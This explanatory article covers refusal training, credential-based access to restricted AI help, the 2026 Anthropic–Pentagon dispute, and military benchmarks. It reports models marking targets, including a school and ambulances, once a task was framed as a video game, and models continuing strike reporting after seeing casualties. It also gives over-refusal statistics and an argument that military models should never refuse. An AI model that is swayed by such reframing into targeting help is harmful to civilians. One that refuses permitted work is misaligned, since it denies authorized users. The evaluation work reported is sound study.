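# Training AI models to help authorized users with weapons, targeting and other restricted work while refusing everyone else

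## Why the right answer can depend on who is asking

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn during training to refuse some requests because helping could cause harm. For example, a model will usually decline to explain how to build a bomb or break into a bank's servers. The rules about which help to refuse for this reason are called harm norms, and most of them assume a user whom nobody has checked. But soldiers, security researchers and biologists do some of this restricted work as part of their jobs, and their employers want AI models to help. Some developers now give vetted users (people or organizations whose identity and purpose someone checked beforehand) help that their models refuse to everyone else.

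A military analyst might ask a model for a ranked list of likely military objectives in a certain district as part of routine work. The analyst is on a closed network, which has no connection to the public internet and where every user has a clearance and a superior. An anonymous user of a public chatbot could make the same request, and that person may be a student, a novelist, or someone choosing a power station to attack.

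The analyst's half of this example has a real counterpart in the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, which merges intelligence from many sources and speeds up the US military's targeting. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September. Commercial models run inside it. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Maven's users have worked with versions of ChatGPT and Grok, which belong to the same families as the models the public uses.

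Answering both users gives anyone online a targeting assistant. The anonymous user could find many of the same places on a map, so the added danger is mostly in the sorting and ranking, but those are the parts that take expertise. Refusing both users can also do harm. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of how models handle military questions, found that models rarely refused, but the refusals tended to be on high-stakes questions, such as whom troops may engage or how they must treat detainees. A soldier who gets no answer there loses access to rules that limit violence. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) found far higher refusal rates in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, using questions that veterans had picked as likely to trigger refusals. They work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models, and they want such models never to refuse. That goes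 further than the example requires, because it assumes that whoever is using the model is authorized.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers set these weights in stages. In pretraining, they feed the model huge amounts of text and other data for weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The resulting base model has learned a good deal about artillery, malware and viruses, along with many other subjects, and does not consistently withhold that information.

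Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen material. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring system rewards or penalizes them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. These pairs can be used to build a reward for reinforcement learning or to update the weights directly.

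Refusals come mostly from this later stage. The training material marks a refusal as the better answer to a request about bomb-making, and from many such examples the model learns a general tendency to refuse. Wybitul (2025) points out in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that such training leaves the capability in place. The model learns to use it selectively, depending on how legitimate a request appears. So a model that refuses the anonymous user can still have everything it needs to produce the analyst's list.

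How legitimate a request appears to a model depends on the text it receives, and the user writes only part of that text. The company running the service can put a system prompt before the conversation, a set of instructions that the user usually does not see. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives OpenAI's own messages the highest authority, followed by those of the developer who built the application, and then the user's. ("System prompt" here covers both OpenAI's messages and the developer's.) The application labels each message with its source, so a user cannot gain a developer's authority just by writing like one. This ranking determines whose instructions take priority, but it doesn't identify who is using the model. When a developer builds on OpenAI's models, the assistant cannot even know whether there is a separate end user.

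Many services also run a classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those it flags as risky. A blocked answer and a refusal can look much the same to the user, but a company can switch off or adjust a classifier without retraining the model. FitzGerald and colleagues counted blank responses separately from refusals for this reason.

When a model is trained to choose between full help and refusal, its response depends heavily on how a request is worded. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gave OpenAI's o3 model two versions of a question about firing a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, both asking for the same facts. The model fully answered the version that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one.

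One remedy is to judge the answer instead of the asker's apparent intent. During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a helpfulness score and a safety score from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product. Even a useful answer gets no reward if it is dangerous, and a bare refusal gets little, so the training favors partial answers. On the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5, which was trained this way, withheld the electrical values and offered safety standards and a checklist for suppliers. In controlled comparisons, the method made answers safer on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses.

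This is an improvement for a public chatbot, but it does little for the analyst, who needs a ranked list and gets an essay on how militaries think about objectives. Similarly, a licensed pyrotechnician gets the same checklist as a teenager. The approach also isn't fully dependable. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a test that keeps the task fixed while changing the stated intent, found that models that looked safe on average could still change their behavior after a minor paraphrase.

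### Identity, permission and purpose

Knowing who is asking sounds like one piece of information. It is at least two, and a third matters that no login supplies.

Authentication means checking that users are who they say they are. NIST's *Glossary*, part of the US standards agency's guidelines on digital identity, defines it as proof that a person holds and controls something tied to an account, such as a password or a security key. Authorization is permission for that user to receive a given kind of help. An analyst who logs in with a valid smart card has been authenticated, but if the analyst's job is ordering spare parts, the system should still refuse a request for a target list because the analyst isn't authorized to receive one. Systems usually check a credential, which is evidence of authorization such as a verified account, a secret key or a connection from a closed network. A user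 who types "I am a targeting officer" has supplied only what NIST calls a claimed identity, an unverified declaration.

The right answer also depends on a third thing, the user's purpose. An analyst with a genuine login and permission may want the list in order to sell it. In Wybitul's account of the dilemma, the harm depends on who made the request and why, but the proposed remedies, such as ID checks, institutional affiliation and professional certificates, mostly address who made it. A biosafety certificate makes a good purpose more likely and gives investigators a name if something goes wrong, but it cannot show what its holder intends when making a particular request.

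### The problem stated formally

Let x be the request, and let a be 1 if the user actually has permission for this kind of help and 0 if not. The desired answer is a function d(x, a). For most requests, a makes no difference. For example, the model should give anyone a soup recipe and refuse to help anyone carry out a massacre. Restricted requests are difficult because d(x, 1) is to help and d(x, 0) is to refuse.

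No model observes a. It gets some evidence e, such as a line in the system prompt, the user's own account of the job, or the fact that a request arrived over a particular network. Its answer is therefore f(x, e), and the aim is to bring f(x, e) as close as possible to d(x, a). *SUDOLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which e is a secret key. The model may draw on all its knowledge when given the key, but otherwise may draw only on the public part and must refuse the rest. The key stands in for a, which works as long as the people who hold keys are the people who have permission.

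A false refusal is a refusal of a request that the user is authorized to make. A false permission is help with a restricted request from a user who is not authorized. If e carries no information about a, the model must help both groups at the same rate, so the two error rates add up to 100%, and training can lower one only by raising the other by the same amount. For instance, a model that helps 70% of all askers wrongly refuses 30% of the analysts and wrongly helps 70% of the strangers.

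Better evidence about who is asking can help a model tell authorized users from everyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask for the list and 200 of them are authorized. Of the authorized people, 60 say nothing about themselves, 80 state a military role in their message, and 60 use a verified account. Of the 800 unauthorized people, 700 say nothing about themselves, 90 falsely state a military role, and 10 use a stolen verified account.

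| Rule | False refusals (of 200) | False permissions (of 800) |
|---|---|---|
| Help everyone | 0 (0%) | 800 (100%) |
| Help anyone with a stated role or a verified account | 60 (30%) | 100 (12.5%) |
| Help verified accounts only | 140 (70%) | 10 (1.25%) |
| Help no one | 200 (100%) | 0 (0%) |

Each step down the table cuts false permissions and raises false refusals. The second rule has the lowest total, 42.5%, and no rule can do better with this evidence. The more differently the two groups behave, the lower this minimum is. It equals 100% minus the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps between the groups' shares in each category of evidence. Here the gaps are 57.5, 28.75 and 28.75 percentage points, so the distance is 57.5%.

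The rule with the fewest total errors may not be the best one, because false permissions and false refusals rarely do equal harm. If one list in the wrong hands does ten times the damage of one list withheld from an analyst, helping the verified accounts serves 60 analysts but does as much damage as withholding 100 lists, so the model should refuse even those accounts. If the army issues verified accounts to all 200 analysts and thieves still hold only 10, helping serves 200 analysts for the same damage, and the model should help. False refusals among the analysts also fall to zero with no rise in false permissions, which no change of rule could have achieved on the old evidence.

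The example makes the second rule look better than it is, because it treats the evidence as fixed. Once people who want the list learn that stating a military role is enough, all 700 strangers who had stated no role will state one, and the rule will help every unauthorized user while still refusing 60 analysts. Wybitul raises much the same objection to judging context from the conversation, since users supply that context and an adversary can make it up. An adversary can also change x. Instead of asking how to modify a virus so that it escapes the immune system, a user can ask a series of routine questions about surface proteins and antibodies, each of which a virology student might ask.

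### Where the condition can sit

Somewhere in the system, something has to make the answer depend on e. There are three places for it.

When the sign that a user is authorized is in the text the model reads, developers use conditional training, which teaches one model to answer the same request differently depending on a credential or a stated permission. Liu and colleagues put a string of ten random tokens (the word fragments that models process) in the system prompt and train the model to release restricted knowledge only when the string is present. This approach depends on the model responding correctly to the credential every time, and on unauthorized people being unable to insert it.

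A developer can train a separate version of the model that refuses less in one domain and offer it only to vetted users. Safety then depends on who can access that version's weights and on whether the extra training made the model behave worse in other domains. Liu and colleagues think maintaining many versions would be too burdensome, as does Wybitul. That seems right for dozens of user groups, but less obviously so for two or three.

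The access decision can also be made by systems around the model, where a classifier detects restricted content and other software checks whether the account has permission for it. This depends on the classifier recognizing the content and on the account records being correct. Wybitul favors this approach as the most practical today, and argues that training the model itself to use verified context would make the system more opaque. Liu and colleagues object that a single answer may mix public and restricted knowledge, so an outside filter could block answers that ordinary users should get.

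Real products combine these. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how responses to one request, for a working exploit of a published software flaw, differ by level of access. The default GPT-5.5 service either flagged the conversation or declined and offered defensive alternatives. For a vetted user, the service wrote the exploit but declined a follow-up request to run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a permissive variant for a smaller group, went ahead and ran it. OpenAI attributes the vetted user's extra latitude to fewer refusals by classifiers. But in one version of the default example the model itself declines, so vetting probably also changes the text that the model reads about the user.

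## Which rules change with the user, and who decides

The function d(x, a) specifies the right answer for each request and each kind of user. A model's developer chooses most of these answers. Businesses that build on the model can change some of them, and governments negotiate changes of their own. In 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, refused to make two changes for the US Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War), and the dispute went to court.

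### Fixed limits, defaults and exceptions

Anthropic trains its general-access models on a document it calls a constitution, which it rewrote in January 2026. A few of the rules are hard constraints, which apply to every user, whatever their credentials. Fortune (2026) gives the example that Claude must never provide meaningful help with a bioweapons attack.

Most of the rules are more flexible. Anthropic's summary of the constitution distinguishes between Anthropic, operators (businesses that build products on Claude) and the end users of those products. An operator can change some defaults for its product. For example, a firm that trains security staff might tell Claude that its users need detailed explanations of malware. Claude then has to weigh that instruction against the harm an answer could do. Anthropic can also add guidelines on particular subjects, including cybersecurity, as long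 as they don't conflict with the constitution.

The Model Spec is structured similarly. Developers and users can change defaults, and alongside its ranking of instructions OpenAI lists commitments on human safety and human rights, which it calls red-line principles. Some of these bind the company more than the model. For example, in a post about its approach to the Model Spec, OpenAI cites a promise never to use system messages to intentionally make the assistant less objective. The promise covers OpenAI's own products, such as ChatGPT, so it would not apply to a model that a government runs inside its own software.

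Governments also get exceptions by contract. Claude's customers agree to a usage policy, which lists prohibited uses. When Anthropic first offered its Claude 3 models to US intelligence agencies, it relaxed this policy to let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying sabotage campaigns or warning of military activity. It kept its bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons.

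The exceptions grew, and by January 2026 the Pentagon's version of the policy permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still banned lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The fullest public record of the exceptions is Judge Rita Lin's ruling in the later dispute, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

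A contractual exception doesn't change the model's answers until someone retrains the model or changes its instructions. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had this problem in 2025. According to Judge Lin's order, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's mission. These look like false refusals, because the CDC was doing its public health work and the model applied the same rules to it as to any other user.

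### What Claude Gov changed

Anthropic's larger answer to this problem was Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers. The Pentagon has used them since March 2025. Anthropic said in its announcement that access was limited to people working in classified environments. It listed four improvements: the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information", understand intelligence and defense documents better, are more proficient in languages important to national security, and interpret cybersecurity data better for intelligence analysis.

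Only the first of these is about refusals, and it is narrow. An ordinary model may refuse to work with a document that has secret markings, perhaps because such a document is probably a leak if it appears in public. An intelligence analyst handles such documents all day and needs a model that will summarize them. Anthropic did not say that Claude Gov will rank targets or help design a weapon.

The announcement also left out most of what an outsider would need to judge the result. Anthropic gave no refusal rates for the old and new models. It didn't say whether it had fine-tuned an existing Claude model or changed the training at an earlier stage, or which requests it had used. Anthropic said Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as other Claude models, but models can score differently on the same tests, and the announcement included no scores. Claude Gov is evidence that a developer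 will build a permissive variant for vetted users, but the announcement doesn't show whether making the model more willing to help in one area also made it more willing in others.

According to the court record, Anthropic runs safeguards on the commercial version of Claude that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. For Claude Gov, Judge Lin's order describes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything. Anthropic can't see the prompts or the scores, and after delivery it can't alter the model or shut it down. To change the model's behavior, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before approving it. The usage policy is therefore "a purely contractual limit", in the court's words, and Anthropic would probably not find out if an officer broke it.

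### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic and the Pentagon had good relations until the autumn of 2025. Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting, and a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Then the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. According to Judge Lin's order, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", and Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

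Anthropic gave different reasons for the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, the company mainly argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, Anthropic's leaders proposed at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to the bans. Michael later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". A military would understandably dislike having to phone a supplier during an operation, but Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond the usage policy.

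On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. On February 24 he met Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was necessary. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

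One of the laws Hegseth used defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief that the case split because he made separate designations under two laws. One challenge went to Lin's court in San Francisco and the other directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

The two courts disagreed almost from the start. Lin blocked one designation on March 26, but the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other on April 8. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, which weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the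 government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on September 25, 2–1. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable to designate a company that would not allow its products to be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, an industry group that had backed Anthropic in court, argues that the decision stretches the law by widening what counts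 as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain where they stand.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on November 20, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would agree, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. That is the most recent report on the petition as of early December 2026. For now, one designation stands and Lin has struck down the other.

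The Pentagon began moving its classified work to other suppliers without waiting for the courts. On September 10, Michael told reporters, including Vincent, that about 90% of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Work on Maven, the targeting system, had moved months earlier. Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute.

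### What the other suppliers agreed to

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The wording of the individual contracts is mostly secret, but some has become public.

Google's terms are closer to Anthropic's than the quarrel suggests. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) relays a Reuters report, itself based on The Information, that Google let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose". Under the same contract, the models reportedly should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision, which are close to Anthropic's two subjects. But the contract gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. If the Pentagon decides that a program isn't mass surveillance,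 or that a weapon has enough supervision, Google has apparently agreed to accept that decision.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 contract has a clause asking for a custom model with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept obtained a heavily redacted copy through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, along with a document that OpenAI and the Pentagon both signed on February 6, 2026. That document indicates that OpenAI accepted the expanded contract that day, about three weeks before Anthropic's deadline.

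OpenAI denies agreeing to the clause. Its spokesperson said the document was an earlier draft, OpenAI had rejected the language, and the signed contract does not contain it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it. The evidence shows that the Pentagon wanted such a model, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI ever promised one.

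As written, the phrase would count a refusal to help an officer plan a massacre the same way as a refusal to explain how artillery works. A developer paid to minimize refusals could therefore train the model to answer everything. It would be reasonable for any customer to ask for minimal false refusals instead.

### Who should set the limits

Hegseth argues that the law should settle the matter. There is a good case for this, because voters can remove a president and a court-martial can try a soldier, while nobody elected Anthropic. The company also can't see what the military does with Claude, so it is poorly placed to judge an operation. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a military can't plan properly around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical tool. Amodei accepted much of this,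 writing in the statement refusing Hegseth's terms that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

The problem with allowing "all lawful uses" is that the department that wants the help usually decides whether it is lawful, often in secret. A court may consider the question years later or never. The law may also be out of date. For example, an agency might lawfully hold many scattered records about ordinary people but lack the staff to read them all, which gives those people some protection. A model that reads every record removes that protection even though the law hasn't changed. This is roughly Anthropic's point about surveillance, and the "all lawful uses" standard doesn't address it.

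Anthropic's point about autonomous weapons is different, because a model may be unable to do a task even if the task is lawful. A developer knows things about its model's failures that a customer may not. This seems to support a warning more than a ban, since the Pentagon tests each model before approving it and a buyer who has read the warnings can decide to take the risk. But much of that risk falls on civilians who had no say in the contract.

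So there is a case for developers keeping their own limits, and even the Pentagon's critics grant that it can then use another vendor. Lin wrote that it is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move off Claude. The courts disagree about whether the government may also punish Anthropic. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling leaves US companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If that is right, a developer deciding what its model should refuse will have to consider the risk of government punishment as well as the loss of a contract.

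But it is unclear how much such limits would achieve. Anthropic kept its two bans, and within about six months nearly all of its classified work had gone to companies with looser terms. According to Fudan University's analysis, a military with many suppliers has little reason to heed any one supplier's policy. Customers who stay sign a promise, but the developer cannot check whether they keep it. A limit trained into the weights would be harder to ignore, since it remains in the model on a closed network. Katsas's worry has some force here, though. The evidence in Lin's court was that Anthropic could not switch Claude off from outside, but a trained refusal can happen without anyone outside triggering it, and testing may miss one that appears only in rare circumstances. If developers build limits into military models, the military should at least know exactly what those limits are.

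EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models, would remove the limits entirely. It argues that a refusal can lead to deaths in combat, and that the soldier is answerable for the decision anyway. This is convincing for a single trained soldier with a question about first aid or the rules of engagement, but much less so for a whole department. More than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil within five months of its launch, and they can't all be authorized for everything. Soldiers also have a duty to refuse plainly criminal orders, so it would be odd to insist that their software never refuse a request.

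Another objection to the quarrel is that Anthropic's two red lines don't cover most targeting work. Neither bans a ranked list of targets that an officer reads and approves, because a human makes the decision and the people on the list are not Americans under mass surveillance. Claude was already close to such work. Fudan University cites a Wall Street Journal report that the US military used it in the January 2026 operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, found that all four companies with 2025 contracts, including Anthropic, had agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

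This objection seems correct. The red lines still have value, since autonomous killing and mass surveillance are serious dangers. But Anthropic's terms would not have prevented Claude from being used to choose targets. The analyst from the earlier example could have asked for the list under either Anthropic's terms or Google's.

### What "legitimately" requires

The analyst's request is legitimate, with a set to 1, only if it complies with both the contracts and the law of armed conflict, the treaties and custom that govern how wars are fought. Under that law, forces may attack only military objectives. They may not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must do what is feasible to check what they are about to hit. Whether a strike meets these conditions depends on the target and the day, so an analyst with the same login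 and the same permission can ask for help with a lawful strike in the morning and an unlawful one in the afternoon.

The expression d(x, a) from the first section needs another variable, s, for the situation, which includes what is in the building, who is near it and how old the intelligence is. A user's credential gives almost no information about s.

A strike can hit a school even when everyone involved has valid credentials. On February 28, 2026, an explosion at a school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed at least 165 people. Fudan University cites Associated Press reports that a missile, probably American, struck a compound meters from the school, and that the school may have been hit during strikes on a neighboring Revolutionary Guard facility. Fudan University also notes that there is no public evidence that an AI system caused the explosion. Janina Dill, an expert on international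 law at Oxford, told the AP that even an attacker who mistook the school for part of the base would still have had to take all feasible measures to verify the target.

US policy makes people responsible for checking. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase is deliberately flexible because missile defense and drone strikes leave very different amounts of time to think, but it gives little guidance on software that drafts the target list for a human to approve. Michael himself told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that the policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating".

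The pace of operations makes this harder. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that US forces used Maven to strike across Iran in an operation that involved 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. Many teams work in parallel, so this rate doesn't prove that anyone rushed, but at this volume much depends on whether each reviewer had enough time and information to say no, and whether the system recorded what the model recommended. Fudan University's analysis treats these as conditions for meaningful human judgment, and proposes prior review, logging during operations and accountability afterwards.

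A login can't convey any of that. A model can still be useful here without having a veto. It could supply the ranked list and note that one site is next to a school and that the latest image of the site is three years old. The analyst would get an answer, which would meet much of EdgeRunner's complaint, and the officer who approves the strike would get a reason to check. This would require different training from what "minimal refusal rates" calls for, because rewarding only compliance wouldn't teach a model to mention the school.

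## How general models treat military requests

In 2026, two companies measured how public AI models respond to military requests. EdgeRunner AI counted how often the models refuse questions that a soldier might properly ask, which gives an estimate of false refusals. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, counted how often the models pick out people, vehicles and buildings as targets, which is closer to a count of false permissions. Both companies chose material likely to show the fault they were looking for, so neither result estimates how often these faults occur in everyday military use.

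### Questions written by veterans

In March 2026, FitzGerald and colleagues published a benchmark with a core set of 221 questions. US Army veterans wrote them without AI, and the main author had spent 20 years in the Special Forces. The questions had to be realistic, common among soldiers and likely to make a model refuse.

Because 221 questions is a small set, the researchers added two larger ones written by AI models. For the first, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, wrote 1,047 questions in 62 categories, such as geospatial intelligence and drone swarms. This set is weak because many of its terms are made up and some of its questions have no answer, such as one about the vulnerabilities of an unnamed carrier. For the second, three models wrote variations on the veterans' questions, and the researchers kept the 1,500 that the same models scored highest.

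The researchers judged the responses in two steps. Software first searched each response for stock phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, a judge model decided whether the response was a refusal, a deflection (a vague reply or a change of subject) or an admission that the model didn't know. The researchers had tried using the judge model alone, but because of its safety training, violent content made it stray from the task and mark full answers as refusals. Two other judge models gave the same verdicts at least 98.6% of the time, though nobody has yet compared the judges' verdicts with human labels. The method also counts any response without a stock phrase as an answer, even if it is evasive or wrong.

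The researchers tested 31 public models and three military ones. These are some of the public models' results:

| Model | Veterans' questions answered | Veterans' questions refused | AI-written variations answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 86.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 58.1% | 41.6% | 72.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 65.1% |
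| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 16.6% | 83.3% | 42.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.5% | 87.3% | 47.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 97.3% | 15.2% |

How often a model refuses seems to depend more on its developer than on its size. Every OpenAI and Amazon model in the test, large or small, refused at least 87% of the veterans' questions. The models from Google, Meta and Anthropic answered between 38% and 54%. With so few questions, gaps of a few points between two models mean little. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, another 12.8% of the responses were blank, probably because a classifier had stopped them.

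EdgeRunner 20B, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with extra training on military material, answered 3.0% of the veterans' questions, the same share as the original. A model can therefore learn a good deal about military subjects and still refuse to discuss them. A second military model, which the company built on Mistral Small 3.2, answered 63.7%, and a copy of EdgeRunner 20B whose weights the researchers had edited to suppress refusals answered 69.5%.

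*ARMOR 2025* found few refusals on a broader set of military questions, so the figures above don't mean that GPT-5.2 refuses 95% of what soldiers ask. The two results are consistent if most refusals are on questions about violence, terrorism and weapons. But a soldier who works on those subjects would get very little from GPT-5.2 and would probably stop asking.

The benchmark should also be read with caution. EdgeRunner sells military models, and the paper concludes that militaries need models built for them from the ground up. The veterans' questions and the variations on them are private, so outsiders can't check the claim that all 221 are legitimate. The company released only the weak set. Developers have since released newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which may behave differently.

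A larger problem is that the score measures how willing a model is to answer, not whether it can tell a soldier from anyone else. The researchers sent the questions through ordinary commercial services, where nothing marks the sender as a soldier. If a soldier and a stranger both sent the veterans' questions to GPT-5.2, it would answer each of them 4.2% of the time. That is a false refusal rate of 95.8% for the soldier and, where a question really is restricted, a false permission rate of 4.2% for the stranger. DeepSeek R1 ranks first because it is more willing to answer, and its rates would be 33.3% and 66.7%. Each pair adds up to 100% because the model has no evidence about who is asking.

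### Targets in drone and satellite images

Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, published on November 17, 2026, examined the opposite error. Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov, who wrote it, were particularly worried about users without government backing. They tested 14 models in three settings. Anthropic had by then added classifiers against weapons development, but no classifier blocked any of their requests, so any resistance came from the models themselves.

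In the first setting, a model's task was to mark targets in a frame of drone footage. Most of the footage was synthetic and came from a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, which Vals AI built with almost 200 camera views. Civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics were placed among the soldiers and armored vehicles. *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that every model marked targets at least some of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 marked at least one target in 71% of trials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 36% and GPT-6 Astra in 6%.

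The researchers then repeated the test and told the models that the task was part of a video game. Sonnet 5.5's score rose from 36% to 82%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 6% to 92%. Terrill (2026), in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*, reports that about half of the models identified targets straight away and almost all did once told it was for a game. The images had not changed, so Astra could already identify the targets in the first round but mostly declined to mark them.

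Antipov (2026) points out in *ИИ выбирает мирных жителей для ударов. Достаточно назвать войну игрой* that these percentages count every trial in which a model marked anything, including a tank, so they don't measure how often models target civilians. Vals AI did find that models often marked civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. Marking a tank is correct if the user is a soldier in that war and a false permission if the user is a stranger, but marking a working ambulance as a target is wrong whatever the user's credentials.

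The second setting tested whether models would stop once they saw the results of their help. A model surveyed an area from a drone and reported whether a person was visible. After each report of a person, the researchers simulated a strike and showed the model an image of the aftermath, with bodies and rubble. Most models continued. In one run, GPT-6 Astra surveyed all 30 locations and saw an aftermath image after 20 of its reports. After one strike, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, wrote in its reasoning that it "must not overthink safety".

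Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the other models described, though it was slow to stop. In one run that Antipov describes, it stopped after eight strikes, whose victims included children, aid workers and a soldier trying to surrender. In one scenario it refused to continue in about 90% of runs, but in only about 20% when the researchers made the images look like a computer game. Opus 5.5 had evidently inferred what its reports were for, but the game-like images led it to a different conclusion.

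The third setting is the nearest to the analyst's request for a ranked list. Models had to mark and prioritize military targets in real satellite images of Minab, taken in 2024 and 2025, before the explosion at the school. A fence had separated the school from the neighboring military complex for years, and in the more detailed images it was possible to make out children on a playground. Antipov and EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) give the results, from 32 trials in each condition:

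| Model | Marked the school | Marked the school when told it was a game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 72% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 34% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 28% |

The older Claude Opus 4.6 marked the school in just 6% of trials, far less often than the newer model, but it may simply have marked fewer sites rather than recognized the school. OpenAI's models probably scored zero because they were declining to mark targets at all, which hid how poor their list would have been. If they had left the building out because they knew it was a school, mentioning a game should not have made so much difference. For Opus 5.5, mentioning a game changed the result by only one trial in 32, presumably because the model had little reluctance to overcome.

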